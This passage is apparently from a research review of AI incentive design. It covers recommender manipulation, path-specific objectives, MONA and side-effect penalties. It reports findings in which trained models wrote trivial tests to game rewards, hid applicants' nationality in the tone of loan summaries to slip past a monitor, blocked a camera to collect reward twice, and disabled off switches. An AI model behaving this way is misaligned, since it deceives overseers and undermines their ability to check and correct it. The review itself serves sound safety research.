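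Carroll and colleagues distinguish this from a control incentive by considering an objective that rewards only the entropy of the policy, meaning how random it is, so the optimal policy is to act as randomly as possible. We can apply this objective to their example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his own views. A maximally random system does each half the time, so Bob is a believer about half the time. He would never be one if the system always did nothing. The system therefore has an incentive to influence Bob by Carroll and colleagues' definition, but it has no control incentive, because its policy would be just as random whatever Bob believed.

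They include such cases because removing the direct incentive to change someone's preferences doesn't prevent the change, as their example of Derek, the unhappy poet, shows. The comparison that matters for a person in Derek's position is between life with the system and life without it.

The definition also has the advantage of giving the same answer for the whole Q-learner and for its score-comparing part, since both have the same optimal policy once the scores are accurate. Because the definition compares probabilities, a company could test whether a particular policy influences people by giving the system to a random half of its users.

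Comparing probabilities misses some changes, however. Suppose a user is equally likely to be in a good or a bad mood. Without the system, a user in a good mood would come to love football, and a user in a bad mood would come to love politics. If the system reverses this, the probability of each interest is still one half, so the definition doesn't count the change as influence. An impact incentive could capture the change, because its definition compares the same user in the same mood with and without the system.

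### The case for a narrower definition

In ordinary speech, someone has an incentive to do something if they gain by doing it, and the random system gains nothing from Bob's beliefs. If Bob became immune to conspiracy theories, the random system would behave as before, but a system that benefited from his beliefs might look for another way to change them. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a system can be said to be trying to influence something systematically only if it adapts to how its influence works.

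A definition that includes every effect on people's preferences covers many effects that nobody minds. Carroll and colleagues point out that teaching assistants and therapy chatbots are largely meant to influence people. When they required a system to leave people's preferences exactly as they would have been without it, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A definition that separates control from side effects lets a designer ask for an agent with no incentive to change preferences, without also asking it to preserve them.

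The table compares the definitions in several cases. In every row except the last, users stay at a polarisation of 0.2 if the system does nothing. In the last row, users drift to 0.7 by themselves, outrage posts keep them there, and calm posts would bring them down to 0.2.

| System | Control incentive on opinions | Influence incentive (Carroll and colleagues) | Policy adapts to how posts change opinions |
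|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | No | Yes | No |
| Model B, whole learner as the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B, score-comparing part as the agent | No | Yes | Only if the scores can change |
| Maximally random policy | No | Yes | No |
| Model B, with users who polarise by themselves | Yes | No | Yes |

Checking only for control incentives misses the harm in model A, and can miss the Q-learner's influence if the diagram shows the wrong agent. Checking only for influence incentives misses the last case, where the recommender leaves its users' opinions as they would have been anyway but benefits from their polarisation. If those users started to become less polarised on their own, the recommender would have a reason to prevent it.

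Neither definition would have led an analyst to predict that Krueger and colleagues' learners would cooperate. Both definitions start from the policies that are optimal for the stated objective, and in that experiment the optimal policy was to defect. To predict the cooperation, an analyst would have had to model the selection process or, for the Q-learner, how it estimated its scores.

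## What happens when the control incentive is removed?

Suppose a company finds that its recommender earns clicks by polarising users. It could reward the recommender for giving users healthy opinions, but then it would have to decide which opinions are healthy. It could instead train the recommender on a reward that stays the same when users' opinions change. The recommender would then have no control incentive on opinions, but it may still change them as a side effect.

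### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a general way to remove a control incentive, called a *path-specific objective*. The designer first identifies the *delicate* variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and an agent that deliberately acted on it could easily do harm. Political opinions are an example, because there may be no acceptable way to rank them in a reward. A market price is another, because the law may forbid trading in order to move it. The reward mechanism can also be delicate, since an agent that tampered with it could remove the penalty for tampering.

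Next, the designer chooses a baseline action and works out what value the delicate variable would have had under it. The agent then trains on the reward that its own action would have earned if the delicate variable had taken this baseline value. If a is the agent's action, ā the baseline action, Z the delicate variable and U the reward, the agent maximises

E[U_{a, Z_ā}]

The definition of a control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, which lets an analyst test whether an agent gains through Z. In this case the agent maximises the counterfactual itself, so gains through Z don't count.

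In model B, outrage posts raise polarisation from 0.2 to 0.7, which adds 0.05 to the click rate. The table compares two versions of the outrage posts with a baseline of calm posts. The original version has a direct rate of 0.12, and a duller version has a direct rate of 0.09.

| | Calm posts | Duller outrage posts | Original outrage posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual click rate | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
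| Click rate with polarisation held at 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

A recommender that maximises actual clicks chooses both the original and the duller outrage posts over calm ones. A recommender with the path-specific objective, which removes the control incentive, rejects the duller outrage posts because they beat calm ones only through their effect on users. But it still prefers the original outrage posts to calm ones, by 0.14 to 0.12, so polarisation still ends up at 0.7 and users are no better off.

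The diagram test explains both results. The new reward depends on Z_ā, which the agent's action can't change, so the model the agent optimises has no path from the action through the delicate variable to the reward. In the real world, posts still affect opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate variable.

In a task with several steps, the designer also has to deal with indirect influence. For example, if posts keep a user on the site longer, the extra time there may change the user's opinions. The path-specific objective therefore ignores both the direct influence of the agent's actions on the delicate variable and their indirect influence through the rest of the environment.

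The designer has some freedom in choosing the baseline. If they have a good simulator, they can calculate how opinions would have developed under a policy they trust. Otherwise, they can use a rule of thumb for how opinions drift on their own, or hold opinions at their current value. But the baseline must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns.

Several older proposals fit this scheme. Rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of the user's original opinions holds the delicate variable at its present value. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tried on their learners, resembles a simulated baseline, but it moves learners around a fixed set of environments. It weakens the incentive without removing it, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced.

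### Pushing people into rivers

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea in a small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1, and taking the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short path and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the short path, the agent calculates that this path would earn nothing, even if it pushed them, so it takes the long path and earns 1.

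If the person is already in the river, the same agent takes the short path. The researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then walked past. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a score that subtracts 11 for each push, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent got −1. The researchers think designers will often want an agent that adapts to an accident without trying to cause one. However, such an agent has no reason to help the person out of the river.

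Their other experiment reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a site may fairly win loyalty by recommending good articles. They kept the population-based training but changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it excluded gains from changing users' interests.

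The experiments used three baselines: users' interests as they were at the start, interests as they would develop under random recommendations, and interests that slowly shifted towards each user's favourite topic. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted further.

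Users' interests still drifted under every method. In this simulation, showing users an article always makes them more interested in its topic, and an accurate recommender keeps showing the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### When is unintended influence safe?

Removing a control incentive protects people only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm by influencing it anyway. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes people type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidental deletion but won't stop an intruder.

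They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because people are influenced from many directions and most can still think for themselves. But if the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise the user without any incentive to do so. They call such cases "incentivized side-effects" and recommend studying them. Showing that a variable is stable is harder than showing that it is unstable, because it requires evidence about every way the agent might plausibly behave rather than a single bad example.

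The puzzle box comparison may also make side effects seem milder than they are. Someone fumbling with a box pushes it in all directions, but a recommender in model A pushes every user towards polarisation every day, because polarising posts also get clicks.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers. A user who clicks on football may see more football and come to like little else, even if nobody is aiming for that result. But an agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to stop users from developing new interests, while an agent penalized for changing their preferences might have one.

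### The sword and the mace

So far, the agent has had a correct causal model. A real system has to learn from data how much of its reward comes through the delicate variable, and it can get this wrong. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* gives the example of a mobile game whose software chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when those new players buy weapons.

One strategy, taken from a patent application, is to match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, credits the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to do this, the designers reward the software for the purchases it predicts beginners would have made if they had kept their original ranking of the weapons.

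Suppose a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword are equally powerful, and beginners know this at first. Losing to either sword teaches them that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes them overrate it. With their original ranking restored, they would buy the cheaper longsword after either match. The software therefore gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent. (It loses nothing either, so it may still do so.)

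If an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, beginners who lose to the mace overrate maces, but they also start learning to fight with one. Ranking and skill now always change together.

| Opponent's weapon | Beginner's ranking afterwards | Skill learned | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Original | Mace | Never observed |

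The software needs the last row to calculate its reward. If it learns from the data that ranking determines purchases, it will predict a longsword there, and the designers' fix will work. But the data fit equally well with skill determining purchases, and if the software learns that instead, it will predict a mace. Restoring the original ranking then makes no difference to its predictions, and it continues to match beginners with maces as it did before its reward was changed.

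Armstrong and Gorman argue that the method will generally be unreliable when the delicate variable shares information with another variable that affects the reward, meaning that knowing one helps you guess the other. A larger dataset might include a few beginners who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but they may be unusual in other ways. One might be an artist who never noticed how powerful the weapons were and bought the mace for its looks, in which case the software would choose everyone's opponents based on what artists buy.

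The same behaviour can have two explanations. If mace skills really are what sell maces, the software has a legitimate source of reward and the beginners' distorted ranking is a side effect, but if the ranking is what sells them, the software earns its sales through the delicate variable and wrongly attributes them to skill. In the second case, if beginners stopped being impressed by flashy weapons and went back to buying longswords, the software would stop choosing mace-wielding opponents once it had retrained on the new sales. It would be adapting to whether its manipulation worked, as an agent with a control incentive does, even though the designers' diagram rules one out.

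Tom Everitt replied in the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives* that control incentives do capture an agent's instrumental goals. He agreed that side effects on a variable are especially likely when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. Armstrong thought the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties here. He is right about what the definition covers, but Armstrong's point still applies to any system that has to learn its causal model from data like these.

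Armstrong and Gorman suggest building the counterfactual around a random future event instead, as the counterfactual oracle does with its coin toss. A fair coin tossed tomorrow shares no information with anything the agent does today, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it. This works for questions that someone can answer without seeing the system's advice. What the coin toss would determine in a matchmaking system is less clear.

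### Cats, pandas and indirect incentives

Koen Holtman, who has proposed similar agent designs, responded to *Counterfactual control incentives* by redrawing the game. The designers could treat the beginner's skill like the ranking and ignore purchases that result from either. But each variable they add to the list leaves the software with fewer reasons to prefer one opponent to another. Holtman remarks that if they keep adding variables, it would be easier to choose opponents with a random number generator.

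He also gives an example in which the method does reduce manipulation. A recommender queues five posts for a user, who leaves the site if they don't click on the next one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they will click on every later panda post.

Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. Five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or about 0.97, so a recommender that maximises clicks will show pandas. If its reward ignores the change in the user's opinion, the panda posts count for 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on, or about 0.66 clicks, so it will show cats instead.

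Holtman describes this as a kind of short-sightedness, in which the agent does less to change the user's opinions than would maximize clicks. The method works here because the first panda post gets fewer clicks than another post would, and makes up for them only by changing the user's opinion. The method would do nothing if the panda posts were also the most clickable from the start, or if every available post changed the user's opinions.

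Holtman prefers to say that these designs *suppress* an incentive. Removing a path to the reward eliminates what he calls a *direct* incentive, but may leave *indirect* incentives, which work through other paths. He introduced these terms for the same reason Everitt's group renamed the control incentive, but an indirect incentive isn't the same as a side-effect incentive.

Suppose a designer removes only the path from a user's opinions to that user's own clicks. If the user persuades friends, who then click, the recommender still gets reward for changing the user's opinions. This incentive is indirect in Holtman's sense, but it is still a control incentive. If the change in opinions were a side effect, the recommender would get no reward from it by any path. Path-specific objectives avoid the problem because they ignore the agent's influence on the user's opinions, whatever those opinions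 later affect.

### Clicks that nobody made

To calculate a path-specific reward for a recommender, a company has to estimate how many clicks users would have made if their opinions hadn't changed. Holtman points out that the standard diagram assumes the recommender has a fairly accurate model of each user's original opinions. In practice, the recommender would have to infer those opinions from clicks. One user's clicks reveal little, so the company would group similar users, and it would struggle to separate users' opinions before they saw the posts from their opinions afterwards.

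Carey and colleagues suggested two ways around this. The company could assume that seeing one post doesn't affect how a user responds to another, or it could train the model on users who had each seen only one post. Holtman considers the assumption false in practice. He thinks the single-post method would work, but it severely limits the training data, so the recommendations may be much worse.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that beyond a single time step, no experiment can determine the path-specific effects that their method requires unless the designers make further assumptions. Suppose good posts make a user stay for an hour instead of ten minutes. The objective should count the extra clicks that come from the longer stay itself, but ignore any that come from the longer stay changing the user's opinions. The company therefore needs to know how the user would click if they had stayed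 for an hour but their opinions had developed as if they had left after ten minutes.

No real user can do both. The study used a simulator, which can rerun the same user with the same random events and combine the results. Designers of real systems must either make assumptions about how people would have behaved or use an approximation. Approximations can still remove the control incentive, but they may reward the wrong behaviour.

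### MONA

One can avoid estimating these effects by leaving all later rewards out of the agent's objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method of this kind, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the sum of its current and later rewards. A MONA agent chooses each action to maximise only

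r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or another program, and judges the action without seeing what it leads to.

The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In the multi-step version, the agent takes several steps that work only in combination, such as blocking a sensor now and exploiting the blind spot later. A person who checks the steps may not notice anything wrong.

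The paper's Theorem 3.1 states that an ordinary agent acting at step i has a control incentive on the state and reward at that step and every later step, while a MONA agent has one only on the state at step i, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof applies the diagram test. In ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to a later reward. In MONA's diagram, the action still affects later states, but no path leads from them to the reward or approval the agent receives for that action.

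If the diagram is right, MONA removes the control incentives it is claimed to remove. The claim about which incentives remain is slightly too strong, because a path in the diagram shows only that a control incentive is possible. The theorem also covers only the stated objective, not the kind of selection between agents that Krueger and colleagues studied.

Any incentive that a MONA agent has to change later states is therefore a side-effect incentive, even when the change is a good result of its work. The agent takes a helpful step because the overseer approves of it, and gets no extra reward when the expected benefits arrive.

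#### Tests, loans and cameras

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward if its tests were valid and correct and if its code passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests were demanding. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA-trained models earned lower measured reward, but their code did better on a separate set of good tests.

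In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of it in the summaries. The model had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and doubtfully for English ones.

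To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model had already reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not.

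*MONA three month later* reports a further test in which the developers started training with an agent that already blocked the camera, and MONA made it stop. Blocking the camera delays the first score and brings a benefit only later, so the agent has no reason to do it once the later benefit no longer counts. In this respect, it resembles the first panda post more than the original outrage posts.

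#### What MONA leaves in place

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that lists the answers its tests expect. The agent also has a control incentive on the approval, so it may gain by making a bad action look good. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent could still take the first step of a longer hack if that step happened to earn a high immediate reward. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks.

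The approval must also not depend on the action's consequences. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated the approval by passing the summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. Scoring the copy's decision had restored a path from the action through its consequences to the reward, and with it the control incentive. *MONA three month later* extends the warning to highly accurate forecasts. If an overseer relies on a prediction market, for example, traders may foresee that a trick will succeed and bid up its approval, without anyone telling the overseer it is a trick.

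This restriction keeps an agent from learning strategies that people can't foresee, including good ones. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later judged it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best possible policy when approval is perfect, and does at least as well as an expert when approval is based on how that expert would continue. Because MONA can miss good strategies, they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they expected people to catch in other ways.

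The original developers computed the approval in Camera Dropbox from a policy that already behaved well, which a designer with a hard problem wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this approval with one learned from examples. The table compares Heath's best run with results from the original developers' published data.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval |
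|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked the reward, but it also rarely did the task. Heath cautions that he trained most versions only once and very briefly, and that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

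## What happens when the side effect itself is penalised?

In model A, where polarisation doesn't affect clicks, a path-specific objective changes nothing. The recommender never gained through its users' opinions, so it keeps showing outrage posts, and polarisation still ends up at 0.7. A designer who objects to the polarisation itself can make the recommender pay for it. Researchers call a penalty of this kind an *impact measure*. The agent then maximises

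E[U − λ·δ(W_π, W_b)]

Here U is the original reward and W is the protected variable. As in the definition of an impact incentive, δ is the distance between the value W takes under the agent's policy π and the value it would take under a baseline policy b. The weight λ is positive and sets the price of each unit of distance. (The thesis that introduced the impact incentive prints a plus sign before λ. With a positive λ, that would pay the agent to move W as far as it could, so the penalty here has a minus sign.)

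Outrage posts move polarisation by 0.5 more than calm posts do, so showing them adds a penalty of 0.5λ. In model A, their click reward is 0.02 higher than that of calm posts, so any λ above 0.04 makes the recommender switch to calm posts. In model B, where polarisation does bring clicks, the difference is 0.07, so λ has to exceed 0.14. The penalty works in both models because it only has to outweigh the extra clicks, whether or not they come from polarisation.

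Whatever the weight, the agent moves W no further than it must for the reward it gets. If another policy earned the same U with a smaller expected distance, it would score higher, so the agent would have chosen it.

### The penalty creates a control incentive

We add the penalty to the recommender's diagram by drawing a new reward node with an arrow into it from the user's influenced opinions. This creates a directed path from the posts through the opinions to a reward. Model A had no such path before, so the designer could rule out a control incentive that the diagram now admits.

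With λ at 0.05, model A shows calm posts and receives a reward of 0.10. If someone reset polarisation to 0.7, the level that outrage posts would have produced, the penalty would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the reward would fall to 0.075. The designer has therefore removed the side-effect incentive to polarise users but created a control incentive to keep their polarisation at 0.2.

That may be what the designer wanted, but the recommender now gains from anything that holds opinions in place. Ward and colleagues warn that it may try to stop users from developing new interests. Suppose one gardening post would turn a user into a keen gardener, and inert posts would not. The recommender then has a reason to hide the gardening post, and to put the user off gardening if they see it anyway. Ward and colleagues contrast impact measures, which lead an agent to try to avoid influencing users, with path-specific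 objectives, which only give it no reason to try to influence them.

Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A penalty based on distance can't exempt such effects, because the distance measures how far a user's opinions have moved, not whether the user is glad of the change.

The penalty also requires the company to know what each user would have thought after seeing inert posts, which nobody can observe. An impact measure has an advantage over a path-specific objective here, because the company can show inert posts to a random group of users and penalise the overall difference between that group's opinions and those of the other users. The penalty then misses changes that cancel out across users, as does Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence.

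### Protecting things that nobody listed

A recommender's designers can at least name opinions as the thing to protect, but a household robot's designers can't list every object the robot shouldn't break. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn a penalty in one task and carry it over to others, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Other researchers looked for a general measure of how much an agent has changed the world.

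Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a weighted penalty for side effects from the reward at every step. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved.

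The designer has to choose a baseline and a distance, and a bad choice of either gives the agent a new reason to misbehave.

### What should the agent be compared with?

An obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. An agent penalised for this loss has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, although its task is only to walk to the other side of the room.

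This is called *interference*. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a formal test for it. The test removes the task's reward and keeps only the added penalty or bonus. If some policy then does better than the baseline policy, there is an interference incentive. In the restaurant example, an agent with no task would still get up and take the sushi.

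The *inaction* baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would be broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can respond with what researchers call *offsetting*: it takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all.

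*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent an agent from undoing its own work to avoid a penalty. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything that has already happened. Once the agent has taken a vase off a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, and putting it back would incur a new penalty.

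The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and from then on it will break even if the agent does nothing more. The usual remedy is to compare predictions of how the world would develop after the action and after inaction.

Even the stepwise penalty can fail, as the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, so it has no reason to close it. An inaction baseline that runs from the start of the task does give the agent a reason to close the door. The 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, but the 2020 paper recommends returning to the one that runs from the start of the task.

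Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why we want the agent to undo its effect in one example but not in the other. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means to the shopping, but it should not undo the rescue, because an intact vase was the goal. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both effects, and the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither.

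Krakovna and colleagues had proposed using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this might also make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished task. Many tasks also have no finishing point, and an agent that is still receiving rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved. The stepwise baseline has remained in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

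These penalties assume that doing nothing is harmless, but a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that, with the stepwise baseline, a self-driving car on such a road would not be penalised for spilling coffee on its seats, because the default outcome at every moment is a crash. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment almost any action eventually changes almost everything, as when an agent's movements affect the weather. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, and a penalty weak enough to let it act may be too weak to prevent real damage.

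### How far has the world moved?

One measure of the distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(x, s) be the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from state x to state s, and γ is a discount of at most 1. The *unreachability* of a baseline state x′ is 1 − R(x, x′). It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

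*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, instead looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline:

average over s of max(R(x′, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Suppose a world has 100 states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box to the side makes 10 of them unreachable, and pushing it into a corner makes 60 unreachable. With no discounting (γ = 1), the relative reachability penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. If both actions make the baseline itself unreachable, each gets an unreachability penalty of 1.

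*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of other reward functions, which can be random. Write Q_i(a) for the most reward of type i that the agent could still earn after taking action a, and Q_i(∅) for the most it could earn after doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)| / Σ Q_i(∅)

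The idea is that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers had in mind, even if nobody has written it down. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five random reward functions were enough for this to work.

The formula also shows how the penalty can stop an agent from finishing its task. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can earn nothing afterwards, so every Q_i(a) is 0, the fraction equals 1, and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this value is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

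Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that is about to be shut down can achieve more if it disables its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

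The penalty for disabling an off switch also depends on how long the agent is assumed to do nothing in the comparison. Suppose being switched on is worth 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing for one step but can still disable the switch on the next, the value it can obtain falls only to 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch now is 1. If the agent is instead assumed to do nothing until it is shut down, the penalty is 250.

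### The gridworld comparisons

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three distances on agents in small grids. They scored each agent from 0 (the behaviour they wanted to avoid) to 1 (the behaviour they wanted).

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the sushi, except with unreachability | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase on a belt | Rescues it | Usually puts it back | Rescues it |
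| Box near a corner | Traps it only with unreachability | Traps it only with unreachability | Traps it only with unreachability |
| Off switch | Leaves it alone | Disables it if only losses count | Not tested |

In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and usually didn't. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with a starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0. An unreachability penalty did not cause this drop, but only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's choices.

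The unpenalised agent also did well with the vase, scoring 0.98, and again a badly chosen penalty made the result worse. The exceptions under the inaction baseline were mostly agents penalised only for irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these agents received no penalty for the rescue and had no reason to undo it.

The unpenalised agent did harm in only one of the three cases, the box, where it took the short route and pushed the box into a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility prevented this with every baseline. Unreachability never prevented it, because even the safe route moved the box in a way the agent couldn't fully reverse.

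For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one with the best score. These are best-case results, because the score used the designers' true preferences, which the agent's reward left out. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. In the box environment, unreachability failed at every weight they tried.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids of their own. Their full method used the stepwise baseline, predicted futures, and a penalty on gains as well as losses. It passed all five tests, and every version that changed one of these choices failed at least one. Their results mostly agree with those of Krakovna and colleagues, but Turner and colleagues' agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the off switch, while Krakovna and colleagues' did not.

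### A larger test

These grids had dozens of states and usually only one thing the agent could break. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before they could work in environments of this size.

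In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a side-effect penalty in SafeLife. Their agents earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells didn't affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent. SafeLife has billions of states, so estimating how easily each can be reached from every other was impractical. The researchers instead used attainable utility preservation with a single extra reward function, which a small neural network had produced from random exploration.

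| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent with no penalty | Reward, relative to an agent with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A penalty that raises the reward is surprising, because an agent already following the best policy couldn't gain from one. These agents were still learning, though, and the penalty may have helped them learn.

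A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state did better on side effects in some of the static tasks, though it usually reduced reward. In tasks where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

The results are promising but fragile. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% before. Using four or eight extra reward functions worked worse than using one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

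### Language-model agents

Few researchers seem to have applied such penalties to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes work on risky tool use as mostly evaluation, plus some guards that run outside the model. One of these guards blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It bans them instead of penalising them, so it would block them even when the task requires them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

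*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest to the older work. It keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the extra reward functions with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

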